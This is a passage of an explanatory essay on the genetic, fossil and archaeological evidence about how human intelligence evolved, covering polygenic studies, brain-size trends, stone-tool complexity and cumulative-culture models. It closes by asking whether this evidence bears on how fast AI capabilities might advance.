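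The samples have to be so large because each variant has a very small effect. Suppose that 10,000 variants with equal effects together account for half the variance of a test score with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the favourable version of each has a frequency of one half. A variant with frequency *p* and effect *a* per copy contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance, which is *a*²/2 when *p* is one half. The total variance is 225, so 10,000 × *a*²/2 = 112.5, and each favourable copy adds 0.15 points.

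Each person has 20,000 copies at these places, of which about 10,000 are favourable. Someone with 141 more favourable copies than average would be expected to score 21 points higher. But each variant accounts for only 0.005 per cent of the variance, and a study would need about 600,000 people to have an even chance of detecting a given one.

### What the largest studies found

The first study of intelligence with more than 3,000 people, in 2011, found no genetic variant that passed the threshold for statistical significance. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals* (Savage et al., 2018) combined 14 groups who had taken various tests, and found 205 regions of the genome linked to test scores. A polygenic score based on these results accounted for at most 5.2 per cent of the variation in new samples. If you guessed that everyone had an IQ of 100, your typical error would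 be 15 points, and knowing their polygenic scores would reduce it to about 14.6.

Savage and colleagues looked more closely at 146 variants that alter a protein. Each copy of a variant was associated with a difference of 0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations, or about 0.15 to 1.2 IQ points. The variant with the best evidence is in the gene SLC39A8. People with the newer version, which makes up 6.5 per cent of copies, tend to score lower than people with the version our distant ancestors had. The newer version is therefore probably a slightly harmful mutation, and it can't be one of the improvements that made our ancestors cleverer.

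Many more people have told researchers their years of schooling than have taken an intelligence test. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used data from 3,037,499 people, mostly customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, and found 3,952 variants linked to years of schooling. Each copy of a typical variant was associated with 1.4 extra weeks of schooling. The study's polygenic score accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in schooling. In one American sample, 7 per cent of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71 per cent in the highest tenth.

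But schooling also depends on motivation, health and family money. The same score accounted for only 6 to 9 per cent of the variation in two tests of mental ability. Okbay and colleagues also stress that the score can't usefully predict how far an individual will go in school, because people with the same score differ so much.

The largest study of intelligence itself is van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*. About 38 per cent of UK Biobank's participants had never taken its reasoning test, and those who had were more educated on average. The team estimated the missing scores from 82 other facts about each person. To check this method, they hid some real scores and compared them with the estimates, which gave a correlation of 0.46. That is reasonably good, since two attempts at the test by the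 same person have a correlation of only about 0.6. After adding data from earlier research, they had a sample of 490,700 people and found 620 variants associated with intelligence. They accept that the estimated scores probably also reflect some influences other than intelligence, such as income.

Van den Berg and colleagues estimated that common variants, including those too weak to detect individually, together account for about 16 per cent of the variation in scores. Studies of twins and siblings put the total genetic contribution at 60 to 80 per cent. Part of the gap arises because test scores also vary for reasons other than lasting differences between people. For measured scores alone, common variants accounted for 22 per cent of the variation. If only 60 per cent of that variation reflects lasting differences, common variants would account for about 37 per cent of those differences.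 Rare variants may explain some of the remaining gap, and twin studies may overestimate the genetic contribution.

Genetic effects also change as children grow up. In *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) followed 6,495 British children between ages 4 and 16. The polygenic score for schooling predicted IQ better as the children got older. One possible explanation is that small inborn differences affect how much a child learns each year, and the effects build up.

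### Comparing brothers and sisters

A variant can be linked to test scores without affecting the brain of the person who carries it. Parents with variants that favour schooling may earn more and live near better schools, and their children would benefit even without inheriting those variants. Such links can also arise because people tend to have children with partners who resemble them. Okbay and colleagues found that couples' polygenic scores were more than five times as similar as their shared level of schooling would predict.

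Comparing siblings is a good way to separate these influences. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child receives, so if the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to do better, the parents' money or neighbourhood can't be the reason. Comparing children after adjusting for both parents' polygenic scores can give a similar result. Okbay and colleagues combined the two methods.

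| Polygenic score for | Effect that remains within families | Explained variation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 56% | 31% |
| Cognitive performance | 82% | 68% |
| Height | 91% | 83% |
| Body mass index | 96% | 93% |

The last column is the square of the one before it. A schooling score that accounts for 13 per cent of the variation among unrelated people would account for only about 4 per cent through its direct effects.

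In other studies, polygenic scores for intelligence lose much more of their predictive power within families than this. In *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, the effect on IQ was 48 per cent smaller within families. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) attributes between 10 and 65 per cent of the prediction of school achievement to the environment, depending on the sample. Okbay and colleagues used data on far more siblings than most such studies, so their figure for cognitive performance may be more accurate for adults. Whichever figure is right, many of the 3,952 variants associated with schooling may have little to do with how well a brain works.

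### Adding up every favourable variant

The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argued that variants already in the human population could combine to produce a mind far beyond any that has existed. His rough calculation assumes that 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that their effects add up. One standard deviation then corresponds to having about √10,000, or 100, more favourable variants than average. He puts von Neumann six standard deviations above average, with about 600 more. Someone with all the favourable variants would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

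The earlier example gives the same answer, because 10,000 extra copies at 0.15 points each add up to 1,500 points. The chance of inheriting them all would be about one in 10^6,000, so the fact that no such person has ever been born is not evidence against this estimate.

Breeders have achieved very large changes this way. After more than 100 generations of selection, the maize strains bred for high and low oil content differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and modern farm chickens lay almost one a day.

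But the figure of 100 depends on a simplification. Hsu thinks most of the variants are uncommon and slightly harmful. In another of his illustrations, an average person carries 1,000 harmful variants and someone three standard deviations above average carries 900. Removing those 900 would raise that person another 27 standard deviations, to 30 above average. Hsu's estimate of 10,000 variants was also rough, since the signal he was looking for was somewhat smaller than the noise in his data.

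A more serious problem is that the effects may not keep adding up outside the normal range. Within it they mostly do, and Hsu gives a good explanation. If one person in 100 carries one variant and one in 100 carries another, only about one in 10,000 carries both. Even a strong interaction between the two therefore barely affects the average, so the effects look additive however complicated the underlying biology is. Okbay and colleagues looked for one kind of departure from additivity among 2.6 million people by checking whether two copies of a variant have more or less than twice the effect of one. They found no variant for which this was clearly true.

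But this explanation may not apply to a genome far outside the normal range. Suppose two variants each slow the same brain process, which only has to reach a certain speed, and removing either variant makes it fast enough. Removing the other as well would then achieve nothing. Nobody has ever had a genome with none of the harmful variants, and many such interactions could matter in it at once.

Height shows how badly the extrapolation can fail. Hsu estimates that about 10,000 variants affect height too. If its standard deviation is 7 cm, a gain of 100 standard deviations would produce a person nearly nine metres tall. That person would be five times normal height and about 125 times normal weight, but their bones would have only 25 times the normal cross-sectional area. Even a gain of 30 standard deviations would make someone almost four metres tall. Egg-laying in hens also has a limit, since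 an egg takes about a day to form. Brains may be limited by their energy needs or by the time signals take to cross them.

A gain of 1,500 IQ points has no clear meaning, because the IQ scale ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how much harder a problem someone can solve. But even a fifth of the 30 standard deviations would bring an average person up to Hsu's estimate for von Neumann, without any new mental mechanisms. That would be a large gain from many small improvements, as the many-small-gains view proposes, although it wouldn't show whether our ancestors' gains came about this way.

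### What everyone shares

The formula 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² shows why gene-association studies reveal little about the difference between species. When a variant reaches fixation, *p* is 1 and its contribution to variance is zero, however large its effect. If a mutation that everyone now carries raised our ancestors' intelligence by the equivalent of 50 IQ points, no study of living people's test scores would detect it.

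Selection also quickly spreads very helpful variants to everyone and keeps very harmful ones rare or eliminates them. The common variants that still differ among living people therefore mostly have small effects. We would expect to find thousands of these tiny effects whichever of the three views is right about our ancestors.

The effect of an environment that everyone shares is hidden in the same way. If all the participants in a study went to school, the study can't show how much school raised their scores. Hsu notes that in some places scores have risen by the equivalent of 30 points over the past century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Genes can therefore explain most of the differences among people who grew up in similar conditions, even though culture explains a large difference between those people and their great-grandparents. Culture could also explain much of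 the difference between people and chimpanzees, as Hanson believes.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1990 that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal within a species. Yudkowsky made the same argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). If a mechanism needs six genes to work and each is present in 10 per cent of the population, only one individual in a million would have all six, and that individual's children would usually lose the combination. Because the mutations depend on one another, the mechanism has to evolve step by step, and almost everyone has it by the time it is complete.

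Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as anyone else. He compared Einstein's advantages to slightly smoother feathers on a bird's wing. Hsu agrees that people share the same complicated "gadgets" and that one person is cleverer than another mainly because of simple adjustments to them. But Hsu expects a great deal from small adjustments, while Yudkowsky puts more weight on design.

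Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised some good objections. One pointed out that a gene can begin to spread when only 20 per cent of the population has the gene it depends on. Another said that selection can preserve several types of individual if each does best when it is rare. In the ruff, a wading bird, males come in three types that differ in plumage and behaviour. The difference comes from a flipped stretch of chromosome, which prevents sexual reproduction from breaking up a combination of about 100 genes.

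Complex differences within a species are therefore possible. But if a common block of this kind had a large effect on human intelligence, it should have appeared as one very strong signal in studies of several hundred thousand people, and none has. The universality argument seems sound for intelligence, so the important machinery is probably fixed. But we can't conclude from this whether a few large changes or many small ones built it.

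A polygenic score calculated for a chimpanzee would be meaningless, because such scores can lose most of their accuracy even between human populations. Okbay and colleagues derived their score from people of European ancestry. In two American samples of people with African ancestry, it was only 11 and 15 per cent as accurate, partly because patterns of linked variants and people's environments differ between the groups. This loss of accuracy is also a reason not to use such scores to compare the average abilities of human populations.

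### What broken genes reveal

Researchers can study machinery that everyone shares by finding the few people in whom part of it is broken. Van den Berg and colleagues identified 26 genes in which rare damaging variants are associated with lower reasoning scores. They cite earlier research which found that a variant in such a gene that cuts its protein short can lower scores by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation (about 4 to 15 IQ points), while common variants typically change them by less than 0.1 standard deviations. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in 76,783 people for damaging variants in genes where selection usually removes such mutations.

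These variants are so rare that they explain little of the difference in intelligence between most people. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes account for about 1 per cent of the variation among adults. In the children they followed, the link between damaging variants and lower IQ weakened with age, so some of these genes may affect how soon abilities develop more than their final level.

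Studies of broken genes give researchers a partial list of the genes a human brain needs. But as with FOXP2, a gene can be essential to an ability without being what changed in our ancestors. Mice and chimpanzees need many of the same genes. To connect such a gene to human evolution, researchers would have to show that it changed in our lineage after the split from chimpanzees, and then test what the change did.

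### Human-specific DNA and recent selection

Some researchers have looked for this connection by checking whether variants linked to intelligence lie near human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in our lineage. In 2019 Yongbin Wei and colleagues reported that genes associated with these regions were also associated with differences in intelligence. In 2021 Amanda Tilot and colleagues found that variants linked to the surface area of the cortex were concentrated in DNA switches that are more active in human embryos than in embryos of other species.

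If the same genes changed in our ancestors and still vary among us, evolution may have kept adjusting the same parts, which would favour the many-small-gains view. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of change occur in similar DNA. Savage and colleagues found that variants linked to intelligence are concentrated in conserved DNA, which has changed little across many species. Human accelerated regions lie in conserved DNA by definition, and often near genes that guide brain development. These regions could therefore overlap with the intelligence-linked variants even if the human-specific changes had no effect on intelligence. A fair test has to compare accelerated regions with other conserved DNA near brain genes. Even a clear overlap would not show what the changes that all humans now share did.

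Researchers can use ancient DNA to track how common gene variants were at different times. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years, along with 6,510 living people. They looked for variants whose frequency had changed more consistently than chance or migration would explain. Variants associated today with higher intelligence scores, more schooling and higher income tended to become more common.

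This is fairly good evidence that selection can act on many variants of small effect at once without any of them reaching fixation, but much weaker evidence that selection favoured intelligence. We have no measurements of intelligence from the Bronze Age, and the same variants may have spread because they improved health or affected when people had children. The period also covers only about 500 of the roughly 260,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. People had already painted caves and settled in Australia before it began, so whatever first made humans unusual happened much earlier.

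### Shared genes for many abilities

Shared genes account for much of the general factor in people's test scores. *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities* reports that scores on different kinds of test have an average correlation of about 0.3, while the genetic influences on those scores have a correlation above 0.5 in twin studies. Researchers call genes that affect many abilities "generalist genes".

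Javier de la Fuente and colleagues confirmed the pattern with DNA in 2021. They analysed gene-association results for seven tests in UK Biobank and found that a single genetic factor accounted for, on average, 58 per cent of the genetic variation in a test, with a range from 9 to 95 per cent. A follow-up, *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, identified 76 genes whose activity seemed to affect all seven abilities, and 62 others that affected particular abilities without acting through the general factor. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* compared 12 tests and found genetic correlations between them from 0.08 to 0.89, with an average of 0.49.

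These results are evidence against a mind made of modules with entirely separate genes, since the correlations would then be close to zero. But they don't show that general intelligence has a single mechanism. Suppose mental abilities depend on 1,000 small processes in the brain, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing, and each ability uses a random 500 of them. Any two abilities would then share about 250. If genetic differences affected all the processes equally, the genetic correlation between two abilities would be about 0.5 (250/500). This is almost exactly the average for the 12 tests, even though no process is used by every ability.

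A mind could therefore have many specialised mechanisms and still show a strong general factor, as long as the mechanisms were built from shared parts. An improvement in those parts would help with many tasks, as proponents of the few-insights view of AI expect, but it could also be one of thousands of slight adjustments.

If our common ancestor with chimpanzees already had a general factor of intelligence, selection had plenty of time to raise it. A gain of one thousandth of a standard deviation per generation would come to 260 standard deviations over 260,000 generations, provided new mutations kept replacing the variation that selection used up. We don't know whether adjusting an ape's brain in this way could produce language or science without some further change to its design. If there was such a change, everyone alive has inherited it, so comparing their test scores cannot isolate its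 effect.

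## Fossils, tools and the accumulation of culture

Fossils and stone tools are the only direct evidence of the order in which things changed after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued that if each improvement to the brain had made the next one much harder to find, evolution should have slowed down as our ancestors approached human intelligence. He saw no sign of a slowdown in this evidence. The step from *Homo erectus*, an early human that appeared about 1.9 million years ago, to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

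Yudkowsky himself objected that anyone can pick three named fossils, and that the first interval between them need not have contained as much mental progress as the second. He answered that brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires all seemed to him to have changed at a steady or slightly rising rate.

### The growth of the skull

Brains don't fossilise, but the space inside a skull is a good guide to the size of the brain it held. The table gives rounded averages.

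| Group | When it lived | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.5 million years ago | 600 to 650 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | 1,000 cm³ |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,200 cm³ |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,400 to 1,500 cm³ |
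| *Homo sapiens* (living people) | 300,000 years ago to now | 1,350 cm³ |

Whether brain growth sped up depends on how one measures it. If brains were 450 cm³ in volume 3.2 million years ago, 1,000 cm³ one million years ago and 1,350 cm³ today, they grew by 250 cm³ per million years in the first period and 350 cm³ in the second. In percentage terms, growth slowed from 44 to 35 per cent per million years. But *Homo sapiens* of 100,000 years ago had slightly larger brains than ours, nearer 1,450 cm³, and if the second period ends with them, its growth rate rises to 51 per cent per million years. Three points are too few to detect a mild change of pace, but they rule out anything like a tenfold slowdown in brain growth.

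*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls of hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees, covering about seven million years. Average brain size could have risen because each species' brain grew over time, or because new species started out with larger brains. After allowing for body size, the researchers found growth within species and no separate trend from one species to the next. Brains also grew faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

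This counts against the idea that brains stayed the same for long periods and jumped whenever a new species appeared. The main weakness is that 184 of the skulls had no matching body weight. Püschel and colleagues filled the gaps with plausible values drawn at random and repeated the analysis 1,000 times, also varying the dates and family trees. Gardner, Püschel and colleagues (2026), in *Competing models of hominin body size evolution*, found a marked increase in body mass in later species of *Homo*, so some of the growth in the table reflects larger bodies.

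In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues also found a gradual increase in absolute brain size between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. Growth within lineages accounted for 64 or 88 per cent of the increase, depending on how many species one recognises. The rest came from larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones disappearing.

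But a smooth curve can hide sudden changes. Du and colleagues calculated how fast brains would grow under steady selection as strong as biologists typically measure in living species. At that rate, about 20 per cent every 300,000 years, brain size would have grown about sevenfold in 3.2 million years, but it actually grew roughly threefold. They concluded that selection probably acted in bursts, separated by pauses too short to show up in the fossil record. Hominin fossil sites typically resolve time only to within about 100,000 years, so a change that took 1,000 generations could look gradual.

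### Whether selection grew stronger

Yudkowsky's most serious reservation was that time is a poor measure of how much selection took place. As our ancestors did more with their brains, having a better brain would have mattered more in competition. If selection for intelligence was ten times as strong after *Homo erectus* as before, equal progress per million years would mean only a tenth as much progress for the same amount of selection. He considered a version in which selection pressure rose a thousandfold.

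He concluded that stronger selection could explain the apparent acceleration of brain growth, even if each improvement was no easier to find than the last. He still thought steeply diminishing returns unlikely, because mutations with very small advantages rarely spread (see the section on genetic differences).

Du and colleagues calculated that brains grew more slowly than ordinary selection could have made them grow, so their size is no evidence that selection pressure was extraordinary. The calculation doesn't rule out strong selection on the brain's algorithms, which needn't have changed the volume of the skull.

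Yudkowsky also argued that if improvements had become much harder to find, other species should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, might have developed a simple protolanguage while our ancestors were still working towards full grammar. He used poison as a comparison, since millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

This is less convincing, because our lineage had close competitors until recently. Neanderthals and Denisovans were alive 100,000 years ago, and the gap between humans and the next cleverest animal looks so wide today partly because those two groups died out. Chimpanzees also lived a different life in the forest, and selection may never have pushed them in the same direction.

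Neanderthals show how little one can infer from brain size. Their brains were at least as large as ours, and Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, found no real difference in complexity between their stone tools and those of *Homo sapiens* of the same period. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and nobody knows whether the way they thought contributed. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, but archaeologists have found its bones alongside stone tools.

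The inside of a skull preserves the brain's volume and a faint outline of its surface. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reports that features of the modern frontal lobe appeared only after 1.7 million years ago, which suggests some reorganisation. But we can learn even less about the brain's algorithms from a skull than from a scan. The fossils therefore test Yudkowsky's claim about how fast brains grew, but his explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is mostly about algorithms.

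### Three million years of tools

Tools are more direct evidence than fossils of what minds could do. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old. By 2.9 million years ago hominins were making Oldowan tools, sharp flakes struck from one stone with another. Acheulean handaxes, shaped on both faces, appeared about 1.76 million years ago. The handaxe then hardly changed for over a million years, according to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), although brains kept growing for most of that time.

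*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) lists 103 innovations and the date each was first well established. The innovations are very unevenly distributed across periods.

| Period | New innovations | Rate per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 7 |
| 600,000 to 100,000 years ago | 33 | 66 |
| Last 100,000 years | 52 | 520 |

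The rate rises roughly tenfold at each step. Part of this increase must be an illusion, because recent objects are more likely to survive and the list divides art into 11 kinds while counting the handaxe as one. Colagè and d'Errico cite research finding that poor preservation can't explain the surge of symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago. They also cite a warning that some present-day African foragers leave very few lasting symbolic objects, so a lack of such objects at an ancient site is weak evidence about the people who lived there.

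Even if we discount this pattern heavily, it is hard to explain by brain size, because brains did not grow during the last 100,000 years, when half of the innovations appeared. Either people were already able to accumulate knowledge and were gradually doing so, or their minds changed in a way that does not show in their skulls.

Colagè and d'Errico also judged the simplest kind of teaching that would be enough to pass on each innovation. Watching from a distance might be enough for some, while others would need a teacher to guide the learner's hands or explain the steps. They concluded that effective explanation, perhaps with gestures as well as speech, existed by 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. They checked their scores with specialists, but the scores remain the opinions of people who have always had language and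 may misjudge what it is like to learn without it.

### Dating the start of cumulative culture

The threshold view needs a date at which tools became too complicated for one person to invent. The best-known estimate is that this had happened by about 600,000 years ago, and it comes from *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024). Paige and Perreault measured complexity by counting the distinct steps in making a tool. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) lists 33 possible steps, called procedural units, such as striking with a hard hammer, heating the stone so that it flakes better, and trimming the surface that the hammer will hit.

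They then estimated how complex a tool could be without cumulative culture, using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the results of striking stone at random, and experiments in which untrained people tried to make stone tools. These baselines ranged from one to six steps.

Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took one to six steps before 1.8 million years ago, no more than the baselines. It took four to seven steps from then until 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterwards. If the date of 600,000 years ago is right, the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans may already have had cumulative culture.

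Larger samples could have produced some of the rise. An excavation that yields 20 tools has about a one in three chance of including a technique used on one tool in 50, while one that yields 500 is almost certain to include it. Paige and Perreault had no information on how many tools each site yielded, and no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa. But larger samples should also turn up more of the simplest methods, and the minimum instead rose from one step to five, which makes it more likely that the change was real.

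The date is less certain. In his dissertation two years earlier, Paige used a similar method on 1,197 collections of tools and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. He found that any speed-up most likely occurred within the past million years, but warned that this result was sensitive to dating errors and to the large number of recent sites.

Counting steps also ignores how they fit together. Emory University (2021) describes research by Dietrich Stout's team, which treated toolmaking as a sequence of actions, like a sentence, and measured how much pattern it contained. By this measure, making a handaxe was about twice as complex as making an Oldowan flake. Key describes the handaxes in this research as the later, more refined kind, so the result doesn't establish a large step well before 600,000 years ago. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations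 of Cumulative Culture* instead counts the levels of sub-task in a method. Striking an Oldowan flake involves four levels, and striking a flake by the late Acheulean method involves six, because the toolmaker has to prepare the edge first.

Whichever measure one uses, a tool that nobody could invent alone is evidence of cumulative culture, but a simple tool isn't evidence against it, because early hominins may have passed on complicated knowledge about plants, wooden tools or tracking animals that would have left almost no trace. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that people lost the knowledge of toolmaking. We would expect this if each generation learned from the last, but also if toolmaking was easy enough for people to keep reinventing it.

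Some researchers argue that early toolmaking was so dangerous and time-consuming that hominins must have copied the technique from one another. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* finds this argument weak for Oldowan and even early Acheulean tools. For later tools, *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* offers independent support for a late start to cumulative culture, pointing out that fixing a stone point to a wooden shaft is extremely difficult to learn just by watching. On balance, 600,000 years ago seems a reasonable latest date for that start, but the earliest date is still open.

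### Why slightly better copying can matter so much

A simple model shows how the threshold view, including Hanson's version, could work. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the knowledge it inherits and adds an amount *i* of its own. If one generation has a stock of knowledge *S*, the next has *fS* + *i*. The stock stops changing when people lose as much as they add, at *S* = *i*/(1 − *f*).

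If people keep half of what they inherit (*f* = 0.5), the stock settles at 2*i*, two generations' worth of discoveries. At *f* = 0.9 it settles at 10*i*, and at 0.99 it settles at 100*i*. The same improvement in copying therefore raises the stock far more when copying is already accurate. Even though people in the model get no better at inventing things, going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the stock by a quarter, and going from 0.89 to 0.99 multiplies it by 11.

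The growth would also look sudden. With *f* at 0.99, the gap between the stock and its final level halves every 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, which is a short time compared with the hundreds of thousands of years over which copying might have improved.

This model has a steep curve but no threshold as long as *f* is below 1. A threshold appears if knowledge also helps people to discover more, as when someone who can already make glue and spears thinks of gluing on the spear's point. Suppose such discoveries add 2 per cent of the existing stock each generation. With *f* at 0.97, losses exceed these extra discoveries and the stock settles at 100*i*. With *f* at 0.99, the stock keeps growing by at least 1 per cent per generation. This is the same kind of threshold as in the earlier glue-maker and reactor examples.

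The model leaves out a lot. It treats knowledge as uniform, although losing one step of a recipe can make the rest useless. It assumes that people can learn any amount, but childhood is short and brains are limited, so *f* should fall as the stock of knowledge grows. It also ignores population size and the way a changing climate can make old knowledge worthless.

The model's most important omission for the dispute about intelligence is that it doesn't explain what determines *f* and *i*. A better memory might raise both. The model can't show whether *f* rose because of one deep change in how people learn or because of many slight ones in memory, patience and attention. It also doesn't support the idea that better copying was a one-time gain, because raising *f* from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply the stock by ten again.

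### The feedback between culture and brains

Henrich's theory offers a reason for *f* to keep rising. As a group's know-how grows, individuals who are good at learning from others gain more from it and leave more offspring. Their descendants are better learners, so the group can hold on to more know-how, which strengthens selection for learning. On this account, culture helped produce the large human brain, which was useful mainly for acquiring culture.

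One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour. The explorers apparently missed the steps that make it safe, and it probably destroyed the vitamin B1 in their bodies. Even with human brains, newcomers would be unlikely to work out those steps in time.

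Key describes similar loops involving the rest of the body. Cutting and pounding food makes it easier to chew, so our ancestors could manage with smaller teeth and jaws, which made them more dependent on tools. Better food also left more energy for the brain. Toolmaking may affect the brain directly, since learning to make stone tools altered connections between frontal and parietal areas in modern volunteers. That shows practice can change an adult brain, but the volunteers' children wouldn't inherit the change.

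Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues simulated the loop in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). Individuals could learn alone or from others. A bigger brain could hold more knowledge but raised the risk of death, while useful knowledge lowered that risk. Natural selection acted on brain size and on how much individuals relied on learning from others.

In many runs of the simulation, brains settled at a modest size. Brain size and knowledge kept increasing together, each driving the other, only under narrow conditions. Copying had to be accurate, knowledge had to be very useful in the environment, and offspring could not nearly all come from a few individuals. It also helped if the ancestors were already good at learning alone, because otherwise there was little worth copying. These narrow conditions could explain why this happened in only one lineage. However, a simulation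 can show only that this feedback loop is possible, not that our ancestors met the conditions for it.

### The case that individuals became cleverer too

If cumulative culture needed clever ancestors to get started, it cannot be the whole explanation for human intelligence. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, explain the large brain without giving cumulative culture a central role. They argue that a large brain uses a lot of energy early in life but helps people get more food later. In a human baby's first year, the brain uses about 65 per cent of the body's resting energy. An adult who has spent years learning to hunt and gather can bring home much more food. In their model, natural selection favours both bigger brains and longer lives when a way of life depends more on learning.

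A simple calculation shows why large brains and long lives go together. Suppose a larger brain brings in one extra unit of food a year from the age of 20. If 5 per cent of people die each year, a newborn can expect about 7 extra units over a lifetime. If only 2 per cent die each year, the figure is 33. A brain that took 15 units to grow would therefore produce a net gain only at the lower death rate. Humans live about twice as long as chimpanzees, so our ancestors had more time to benefit from what they learned.

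Much of the learning Kaplan and Robson have in mind is learning by doing, which would favor a brain good at solving problems. But young hunters also learn from other hunters, and the model doesn't separate the two kinds of learning. The puzzle-box experiments suggested that children outperform chimpanzees even when the children work alone.

The dates of brain growth and cumulative culture provide a better test. By a million years ago, brains had more than doubled from 450 to about 1,000 cm³. If cumulative culture began only around 600,000 years ago, it can't have driven that growth, which is a problem for the view that culture explains almost everything. Something else must have made bigger brains worthwhile, such as individual problem-solving, social life or simple kinds of copying. If cumulative culture began two million years ago, as Paige's dissertation suggested, Henrich's loop could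 account for nearly all of the growth.

### Lost skills in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand people had a toolkit of about 24 items, while groups on the mainland had hundreds. Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and eating fish around 3,500 years ago. In 2004 Henrich argued that the population had been too small to maintain complicated skills.

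In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, by an average of α, but their results vary by an amount β, and occasionally one does better than the teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where *N* is the number of learners. A skill survives only if *N* is at least *e*^(α/β − 0.577).

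Harder skills have a higher ratio of α to β. A skill with a ratio of 8 needs a population of about 1,700 to sustain it, and one with a ratio of 10 needs about 12,400. A population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. If this is right, our ancestors could have crossed the threshold for cumulative culture just by becoming more numerous or meeting their neighbours more often, with no change in their brains.

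The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the life they led. Foragers tend to have elaborate toolkits where food is scarce for much of the year and failing to get it is dangerous, and Tasmania was less demanding. The Tasmanians could get plenty of seal, wallaby and shellfish, so they may have had good reasons to give up fishing.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues made a broader attack in 2016. They objected that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and if people copy only their parents, the number of other people matters little. Henrich and his colleagues answered that learners often start with their parents and later turn to someone more skilled. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* adds that population size matters much less in such models when complexity means how parts depend on one another.

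Evidence from outside Tasmania gives Henrich some support. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. The smallest society had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while the largest, Hawaii, had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, larger groups were better at preserving a complicated design for a virtual fishing net. But ten societies are a small sample, and a laboratory task lasts minutes rather than generations. Population size probably matters in some circumstances, but Tasmania is a poor test of this because isolation, climate and diet also changed there.

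Neither side attributes the Tasmanians' simple toolkit to their brains, which were the same as everyone else's. This is a reason for caution in inferring intelligence from much older tools. Handaxe makers may have kept the same design for a million years because they could not think of a better one, because they were too few to preserve improvements, or because they had little need of them.

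## Whether the inference carries over from evolution to engineering

Even if biologists proved that a small change to an ape's brain had opened the gap between humans and chimpanzees, that alone would not be a reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Engineers find improvements through a very different process from natural selection.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano (2018) gives the best-known reason for doubt in *Takeoff speeds*. He considers the human lead over chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred in forests, and doing so depends only partly on the abilities needed for science, technology or culture. Since nothing had favoured those abilities for their own sake, a simple change might have improved them enormously.

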